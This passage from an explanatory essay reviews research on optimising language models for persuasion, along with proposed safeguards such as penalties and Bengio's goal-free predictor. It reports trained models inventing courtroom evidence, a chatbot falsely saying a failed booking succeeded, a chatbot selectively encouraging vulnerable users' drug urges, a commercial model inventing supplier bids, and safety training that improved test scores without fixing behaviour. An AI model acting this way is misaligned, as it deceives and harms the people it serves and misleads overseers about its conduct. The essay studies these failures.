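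The prosecutors were versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model played the juror. Training lasted 100 steps and used 1,121 trials, and testing used another 100 trials. The prosecutor's instructions were to maximise the probability of conviction, but also to "be honest about what you present".

Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average, and the larger by 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86. The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible rise is 0.9. Over the same 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

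After training, 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who starts at 0.5, contained fabricated evidence, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror was instructed to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof, which the real evidence often couldn't provide.

In one trial, David Gutteridge and another man were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, which a constable had found under a bed in a back room. After the first round, the juror's belief stood at 0.45, and the juror complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the second round, the trained prosecutor filled these gaps by inventing a confession note in Gutteridge's handwriting and surveillance video from a pub. The Old Bailey records end in 1913, before such video existed.

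The prosecutor also invented evidence when it hardly needed any. In a forgery trial, the juror's belief had reached 0.92 before the last round, and the real evidence included a letter in which the defendant admitted that the documents weren't genuine. The prosecutor still added a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession. The reward could still rise by 0.08, and it included no penalty for lying.

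The researchers then tested the trained models on two tasks they had not been trained for, persuading a buyer to view a house and advising a patient on nutrition. Both models fabricated substantially more than they had before the courtroom training, and the larger model's number of fabrications more than doubled.

### Which tactics moved the juror

The rising number of fabrications is evidence against the idea that a persuader will stay honest because honest arguments work best. To find which tactics accompanied the largest changes in belief, the researchers also examined 8,800 conversations for 42 tactics, 31 of which they classed as legitimate and 11 as misaligned.

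A simple comparison would be misleading because some trials have stronger evidence than others, and some models and instructions produce better arguments. The researchers therefore adjusted each conversation's final belief y:

ỹ = y − α − β

Here α accounts for the model and its instructions, and β accounts for the trial. Suppose a model with certain instructions averages 0.50, and a trial with strong evidence usually ends 0.20 higher. The expected result is then 0.70, so a conversation that ends at 0.85 has an adjusted belief of 0.15. The researchers made the same adjustment to whether each conversation used a given tactic, then calculated the correlation between adjusted belief and adjusted tactic use.

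Distorting real evidence, inventing new evidence and *belief coercion* were among the tactics most strongly correlated with larger belief shifts. Belief coercion means dictating what the juror should conclude, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. Logical appeals and anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point, also correlated with larger shifts. Honest argument appeared to work too, but the reward did not favour it over dishonest argument. The correlations don't prove that any tactic caused the shift, because a longer and more detailed argument might be more convincing and also contain more tactics.

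The juror was also unusually easy to lie to. It was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed "is always true". Unlike in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, nobody enforced this rule. There was also no defence lawyer to question where the note came from.

The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how well invented evidence would work in a real court. It is more relevant where people trust the speaker and can't easily check the claim, as with the gym member whose assistant mentions a cancellation fee. The juror was a model, not a person, but large experiments with people have also found that methods that make models more persuasive can make them less accurate.

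The list of misaligned tactics is narrower than El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and cues that work unconsciously all count as legitimate. The gym assistant's guilt trip would count as aligned, so the tally of misaligned tactics may miss some manipulation.

### Smaller changes in sales, elections and social media

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a milder kind of optimisation on three commercial and political tasks. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for a candidate or two posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between the two drafts. The model was then trained to imitate the majority's choice, so it learned from best-of-two selection. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both drafts.

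The paper's best-known figures are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch beat the original model's 56.3% of the time. The table pairs results from the same run. Its last two columns give the share of messages that an AI judge flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (the other tasks).

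| Task | Model and training | Wins against original | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, choices | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
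| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The judge checked every pitch three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% as deceptive before training, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% afterwards. The variation between checks could explain the whole rise.

The increase in flagged social media posts from Qwen is much firmer, from about 17 to 49. But Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more readers. With the original audience, 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and harm got worse. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with demographic details such as age and income, only 13 of 20 did, and disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Populist language increased with both audiences, but El and Zou's decision to count it as misalignment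 is debatable, since many human candidates use it sincerely.

Training may have caused some of the errors by making the model less careful with its source, rather than by teaching it effective lies. One post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80, while the news article said at least 78, a difference that would hardly make the post more engaging.

El and Zou also tested one trained sales model on people, who chose its pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result of 55.9%, so the persuasive gain carried over from a simulated audience to people, unlike the gains of Lewis and colleagues' trained negotiator. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the test didn't compare honest pitches with deceptive ones.

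### Lying for a good rating

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to mislead people even when its objective doesn't include their beliefs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated users' approval, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings.

In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage the user from taking the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The reward covered only the rating, and the chatbot could improve it by changing what the user believed or wanted.

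In another task, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers described some users as gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and had them rate it highly when it encouraged their urges. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 20 random conversations would have about a 67% chance of finding no vulnerable users.

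Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their four tasks unrealistic. A company therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many such users it has. But the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tasks at the start.

### A commercial model told to make money

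All these models are small. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests much stronger ones in a simulated business, without training them for it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The model starts with $500, and its main score is based only on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

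In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending test, with an average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it invented bids from suppliers. Lying about a rival bid can work in bargaining because the other side usually can't check it. Five days before press coverage of the test, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Both reports could be true, since a model may be honest in most conversations and still lie when a lie would earn money.

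TechRepublic attributes the record to a competitive simulation, but TechFeed attributes it to the version in which each model runs its business alone. In a separate contest between models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000.

The result doesn't show how much the invented bids earned, because nobody ran an honest version of Opus 5 for comparison. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse in the simulation, though it still took part in some price-fixing. Honesty may have lowered its earnings, but successive models also differ in many other ways.

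### Whether the model knows its claims are false

The Old Bailey study also tested whether its prosecutors knew that their invented claims were false, as the stricter definition of deception requires. It collected fabricated claims from the beginning, middle and end of training, then asked the models from each stage whether the claims were accurate. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the list of evidence. In the other version, it saw the conversation up to just before the false claim, and then the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer for the record.

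The models classified some of their invented claims as false and others as true, so only some of the fabrication was knowing. As training went on, the inventions became easier to identify as false, but the models became worse at identifying them when tested on the same claims. All the models made more mistakes when they were still playing the prosecutor.

Every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would appear to have lost its ability to detect fabrication. Mixing in real evidence would distinguish the two. An answer given afterwards also doesn't show what influenced the model's wording when it first made the claim.

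The prosecutors' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In a trial for an assault on 3 November 1849, a model acting as prosecutor with a list of forbidden tactics wrote that it would make no false claims. It then introduced a letter dated 1 November, which it said was written a week before the attack and contained a threat from the defendant. No such letter was in evidence, and the threat in the text it quoted was aimed at the defendant. The model's reasoning is consistent with either lying or serious confusion.

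Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let their trained chatbots write private notes before answering. Some notes were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often they contained distorted arguments for whatever training had rewarded. Training hadn't included such notes, so it had not taught the chatbots these arguments directly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that commercial models also justify to themselves misconduct that training has rewarded. If so, searching a model's reasoning for admissions of lying will miss many of its false claims.

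### What reduces the lying

The first method tested in the Old Bailey study was to give the prosecutor a list of the 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics. Before any reinforcement learning, the list reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Training on 614 conversations without forbidden tactics helped more, with reductions of 45.1% and 16.4% when the examples came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

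Most of this improvement disappeared once the researchers began rewarding belief shift again. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others, but they also went back to using forbidden tactics.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic that the AI judge found in a conversation. With a stubborn juror, the penalty for three kinds would cancel the largest possible gain in belief. The table shows the results after 200 steps for models whose instructions all included the list of tactics.

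| Model | Misaligned tactics | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion, with GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion, with GPT-5.4-mini examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without the penalty or the list, the belief shift had grown by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, in half as many steps. Training for honesty therefore greatly reduced the gain in persuasiveness, but the penalised models still became more persuasive than they had been before training. In the case of the stolen clothes, one of them raised the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.82 in two rounds and won a conviction by arguing from the constable's testimony, without needing the forged confession.

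The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted claims. One reason may be that it counts each kind of tactic only once, so the prosecutor receives the same penalty for six invented documents as for one. Penalising every fabricated claim might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also trained the prosecutors to recognise fabricated evidence, in case the models were inventing it by mistake. The models became almost perfect at recognising it but used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before, so ignorance can't be the main reason for the misconduct. The penalty made the models behave better without making them much better at spotting fabrication.

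A model trained against an AI judge may also learn to avoid only what that judge detects. In this experiment, the same model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the results. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations, including some from penalised models, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. But the students saw the verdicts first, which may have influenced them. The overall pattern was similar with a DeepSeek model as the juror and with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor.

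Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, penalised false beliefs instead of forbidden tactics. Their score compares the listener's beliefs with the truth at the start and end of a conversation of n messages:

(distance from truth at the end − distance at the start) / n

Suppose a house has a garage but isn't quiet, and the buyer starts out giving each feature a probability of 0.5. The buyer's total distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the seller falsely claims that the house is quiet and raises that probability to 0.9, the distance grows to 1.4. If the seller instead says truthfully that it has a garage and raises that probability to 0.9, the distance falls to 0.6. The two statements would score the same on belief shift, because each moves a belief by 0.4.

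This score correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79 over 60 conversations, higher than the four alternatives the researchers tried. But if a seller makes both statements, the total distance stays at 1 because the true statement offsets the false one. And if the buyer's belief doesn't change, a seller who never mentions the noisy road scores no worse than one who had nothing to hide.

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce this score in the house-selling task. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version of the same model. The paper reports this as a "77.6% reduction", but the researchers had rescaled the scores, so it doesn't mean 77.6% fewer lies. The trained model's score for task success was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. That is a substantial loss for a seller, although the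 paper describes it as small.

Abdulhai and colleagues kept the seller effective with a simpler method, training a model to imitate a filtered set of conversations. It scored 0.25 for deception and 0.52 for the task. They did not then reward the model for persuading buyers, whereas in the Old Bailey experiment that kind of reward undid the effect of training on clean examples. Instructions were unreliable here too, as one 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 for deception despite being instructed to be truthful.

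Removing bad examples from the training data can also backfire. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some tasks, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. A company that relied on those tests could release the chatbot in the mistaken belief that it had solved the problem.

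## Evidence from conversations with people

Most of the persuaders described so far practised on simulated listeners, and researchers tested very few of them on people. The largest experiments with people come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. In some of the conversations, a program chose the most promising of several drafts before each reply, which makes this the largest human test so far of a language model joined to a search for persuasive text.

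### What moved people's opinions

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their view, and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, so they could estimate each one's effect on persuasion.

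| What changed | Comparison | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times the training computation | 1.59 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Imitation training | Trained on successful conversations or not | 0.26 |
| Selection among drafts, open models | Best of 12 against a single draft | 2.32 |
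| Selection among drafts, commercial models | Best of 12 or 20 against a single draft | 0.63 |

For comparison, a model simply told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points. The gain from imitation training is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The effect of model size is uncertain for commercial models, because each company also trains its models in its own undisclosed way. Among those models, ten times the computation added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Later training seems to matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the company meant to make the model more persuasive or did so as a side effect of making it more appealing to users.

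Personalisation had little effect on persuasion. Some models received the participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and nine further details such as age, education and party. None of the three ways of using this information added more than one point.

Instructing the model to use facts did better than seven alternatives. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, deep canvassing (which begins by drawing out the listener's views) and moral reframing (which appeals to the listener's values), did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Another set of instructions described all the techniques and let the model choose among them during the conversation, much as GDP-Zero's planner chooses between dialogue acts, but without the search. The instruction to use facts beat it by at least 0.9 points.

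### Picking the best of twelve replies

To build the selection system, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would turn out to be. They trained it on 56,283 conversations with participants whose change of opinion the researchers had measured. Before each reply, the persuader wrote at least 12 drafts (20 in the last of the three studies), and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

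This is a one-step search that uses best-of-k selection with belief shift as the objective. The scoring model serves a similar purpose to AlphaZero's value estimate, but the program never simulates how the person might reply. Unlike the simulated listeners in earlier experiments, the scoring model learned from real people's reactions.

Using a scoring model to select among drafts added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, went from moving people about 6 points to about 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. But a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored every draft. Nobody has tested whether a small scoring model would do as well.

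With commercial models, selection made no difference in one study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suggest that commercial training makes a model's drafts similar, so the scoring model has little to choose between. If so, a search would need more varied drafts to help a current chatbot. All the drafts in this experiment came from the same instructions, and the researchers expect choosing among drafts with different strategies to work better.

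Selection also reduced the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. This is a much smaller change than reinforcement learning caused in the Old Bailey experiment, probably because selection can only pick from what the model already writes. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive.

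### More claims, and more false ones

GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated 81% of them accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. All the sampled messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the sample is weaker evidence that the ratings are right for other models.

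Models that made more claims persuaded more. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. The extra claims were often wrong. When the March GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August one.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive (the difference was −0.73 points, which could be chance). The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades people, though the result seems to contradict the Old Bailey study, where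 invented evidence went with larger shifts in belief. The studies also differed in that Old Bailey jurors had been told that all the evidence was true.

The researchers also looked for the combination of model, instructions, personalisation and training that persuaded people most. The best combinations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average. With the best combinations, models made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, so a designer who optimised only for persuasion would have ended up with about seven times as many, even if the inaccurate claims did nothing to persuade people.

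The number of claims explains less of the gain from selection. Choosing among drafts raised the open models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The 0.30 estimate comes from comparing instructions and may not hold for selected replies, but the gap is large. The scoring model probably also selected for something else that persuades people, but the study doesn't identify it.

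### Debaters and canvassers against ordinary chatbots

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper describes no planner, no selection among drafts and no training for persuasion. For the political conversations, each model received the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts. The models answered after less than a second, which left no time for a 35-second search like GDP-Zero's.

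The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The people they talked to didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. Among listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

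The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the humans and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. They also made a version of the AI that wrote messages of human length at human speed. The table compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same study, so the differences don't exactly match the pooled figures above.

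| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Shift compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Coaching may have added very little, since the debaters' improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

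In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The paper's first version described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version says more than three times. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The estimated difference of 14.7p is much more precise, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

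The revision also narrowed the paper's conclusion. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the original claim that AI beat "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The new version limits the claim to text conversation and the experts tested. It adds that experienced salespeople, negotiators, politicians, or someone the listener already knows and trusts might do better.

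### Whether information is enough

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it delivered more information. When they slowed it down, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by only about 7. Across the 13 groups of persuaders and AI models in the first two experiments, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for that number, no clear difference in persuasiveness remained between AI and people.

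If this explanation is right, language models don't need planning to be persuasive. They can write 37 relevant claims because they know a great deal and write quickly, and that was enough to beat champion debaters. A planner that searched for persuasive messages might mostly find ones with more facts, which a one-line instruction already produces.

Accuracy seems to matter much less than quantity. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05. Listeners therefore can't be relied on to punish dishonesty, and a persuader loses little by being wrong.

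But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters therefore persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or responded more closely to what the listener said. A planner might improve those skills.

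The experiment also changed the length and speed of the messages together, so it can't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of waiting a minute and a half for each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make the case look strong. A long list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this listener. If so, a planner that found that argument early could persuade with five claims instead of 37. The small benefit of personalisation in 2025 counts against this, since knowing a person's views and background should also help to find the right argument. However, personal details are a poor substitute for asking the person a good question and using the answer.

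Planning may therefore matter most when the persuader can say only a little at a time. A chatbot that sends text messages or talks on the phone has to choose its best argument instead of fitting several into a 300-word message.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was statistically significant. In a new donation test about four and a half months after the first, the researchers detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

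An effect of 1.9 points after a single conversation of about 14 minutes is still notable, and makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it is far less impressive than the headline result. Neither study tested the important question of whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. It is also unknown whether the extra persuasion from selecting among drafts fades faster or more slowly than the rest.

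### The gap between experiments and the world

AI's persuasive advantage over people is recent. Tadepalli summarises a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people. The results varied greatly, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The later experiments combined newer models with live conversation and good instructions, so they don't necessarily contradict the earlier average.

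*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, still puts AI's persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world than to experiments in which people gave away fractions of a pound. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing ideologies, which a 14-minute chat about policy doesn't test.

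For Simon, the main obstacle outside experiments is getting attention from people who aren't paid to give it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by examining both whether voters would receive a message and whether they would accept it. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the cost of generating text alone would suggest.

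Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. In his texting campaign, 1.7% of voters replied. Even if every one of them had a full conversation and moved by 13 points, the average shift among everyone targeted would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, which is too small for an opinion poll to detect. The same calculation weakens his conclusion, because AI could be very persuasive in conversation and still have no visible effect on an election. The lack of visible influence is good evidence that AI has not had a large effect so far, but not that it fails to persuade the people who talk to it.

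Many people already talk to chatbots without being paid to. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American candidates now try to influence what chatbots tell voters about them. One candidate for a transit board near Denver created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia, because chatbots seemed to have no information about the race. In the same report, David Rand of Cornell University describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which conversations lasting about six minutes changed some people's choice of candidate. The effects were perhaps three to four times as large as those of a standard political advertisement.

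Assistants already have the attention of voters who consult them, but they usually don't have the goal of winning votes. The Denver candidate only wanted them to know that he was running. The danger would come from an operator who gave a popular assistant that goal, or from training that accidentally rewarded it for changing people's minds.

Another reply is that experiments may underestimate what existing models can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In OpenAI's test, hired raters placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts on the live forum, the model reached the 98th percentile. The forum's users were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment, which answers two of the usual objections. However, the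 two tests measured success differently, and the Zurich accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. The difference could come from the false identities, the change of judges or better arguments, and the comparison can't separate them. The forum's users had also asked to be persuaded, unlike the people campaigns try to reach.

### The same model with and without planning

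None of these large studies tested planning over several turns. The 2025 study compared models with and without a one-step search, and the 2026 study used no search. GDP-Zero's test with people compared a planner with the same model without planning, but with only about 40 people per system. The Facebook negotiator from 2017 also did better against people when it simulated the rest of the conversation, but it was a very small model by current standards, and its task was to negotiate how to divide items such as hats and books.

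The missing experiment would randomly assign people to talk to one of three versions of a current model. One would answer normally, another would send the best of several drafts, and the third would also simulate the next few turns after each draft before choosing. The two searching versions would use the same scoring model, trained on real conversations. All three would have the same facts and instructions, and the normal version would get as much computing time to think as the others used for searching. Their messages would also have to be equally long and arrive after the same delay, since results from the slowed-down AI showed how much length and delay can matter together.

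Researchers would need to check every claim and contact participants again a month later. If planning helped only by adding more claims, better instructions would probably work just as well. A benefit that remained when the number of claims was held equal would be the first strong evidence that planning makes a current language model more persuasive to people. Testing both long and short messages would also show whether planning helps more when space is limited.

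The experiment would need about 7,000 conversations per version to detect a difference of one point, or about 1,700 to detect a difference of two, judging by the precision of the comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI. This is feasible, since the 2025 study was larger and the AI Security Institute already has the data needed for a scoring model: tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. The institute doesn't share the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because they contain personal data and partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

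## Proposals to separate, limit or regulate goal-directed search

Withholding transcripts is one way to make persuasive AI systems harder to train. Other proposals would remove the systems' goals, limit how far ahead they are rewarded for planning, restrict who may build them, or test them before release.

### A predictor without a goal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants to build AI that predicts and explains without trying to achieve anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, called Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to simple ones that fit well. Another uses these theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

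In their view, an agent must have intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to be dangerous. A system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very few ways of acting on the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The training data would record an advertisement as "the gym claimed that its classes cure back pain", not as the fact that they do. The predictor must then estimate separately whether the claim is true, which a system trained to shift people's beliefs never has to do.

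Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the system's answers. For example, the system could predict that a guilt trip would stop a gym member from cancelling, but its developers couldn't reward it when she stayed, or choose between two versions by how many members each one kept.

The paper illustrates the idea with a number that moves left or right at each step, partly in response to the system's forecasts. To steer the number toward +5, the system would have to push it right from both −3 and +3. A strict form of the requirement makes the system treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways, so if it pushes right at −3, it must push left at +3 and can't steer toward +5. The protection is incomplete because the system could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

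Bengio and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training scores, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. The paper doesn't measure either number. It argues that R is small because a harmful plan needs many wrong predictions that fit together, which rarely happens by chance, and that C is small because training has no signal that would favour them. The argument doesn't apply to harm that a single wrong answer can cause, such as a false claim about back pain.

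### From predictor to persuader

The main objection is that a predictor becomes an agent once a program repeatedly queries it for the action that would achieve a goal and then carries out that action. In the same way, a network that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when a program plays the highest-rated move.

This is a serious problem for persuasion, because an accurate predictor would give planners the predictions they currently lack. The gym could use it to score its assistant's drafts, and the chosen message could be a lie even if every prediction was accurate. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent to do it.

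Bengio's 2025 proposal lists tailored propaganda among the predictor's possible misuses, along with turning it into an agent by querying it repeatedly. At his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, an audience member asked whether a superintelligent predictor would naturally turn into an agent. Bengio (2025) replied that this would happen only if people decided to do it. By April 2026 he was working on such an agent. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that one can ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and build an agent's policy from the answers. People could then inspect the goals, because they would be in the surrounding program instead of hidden in the network.

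The predictor would also act as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. In the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, a program compares the predicted probability of a specified harm if it releases an answer (p₁) with the probability if it withholds the answer (p₀):

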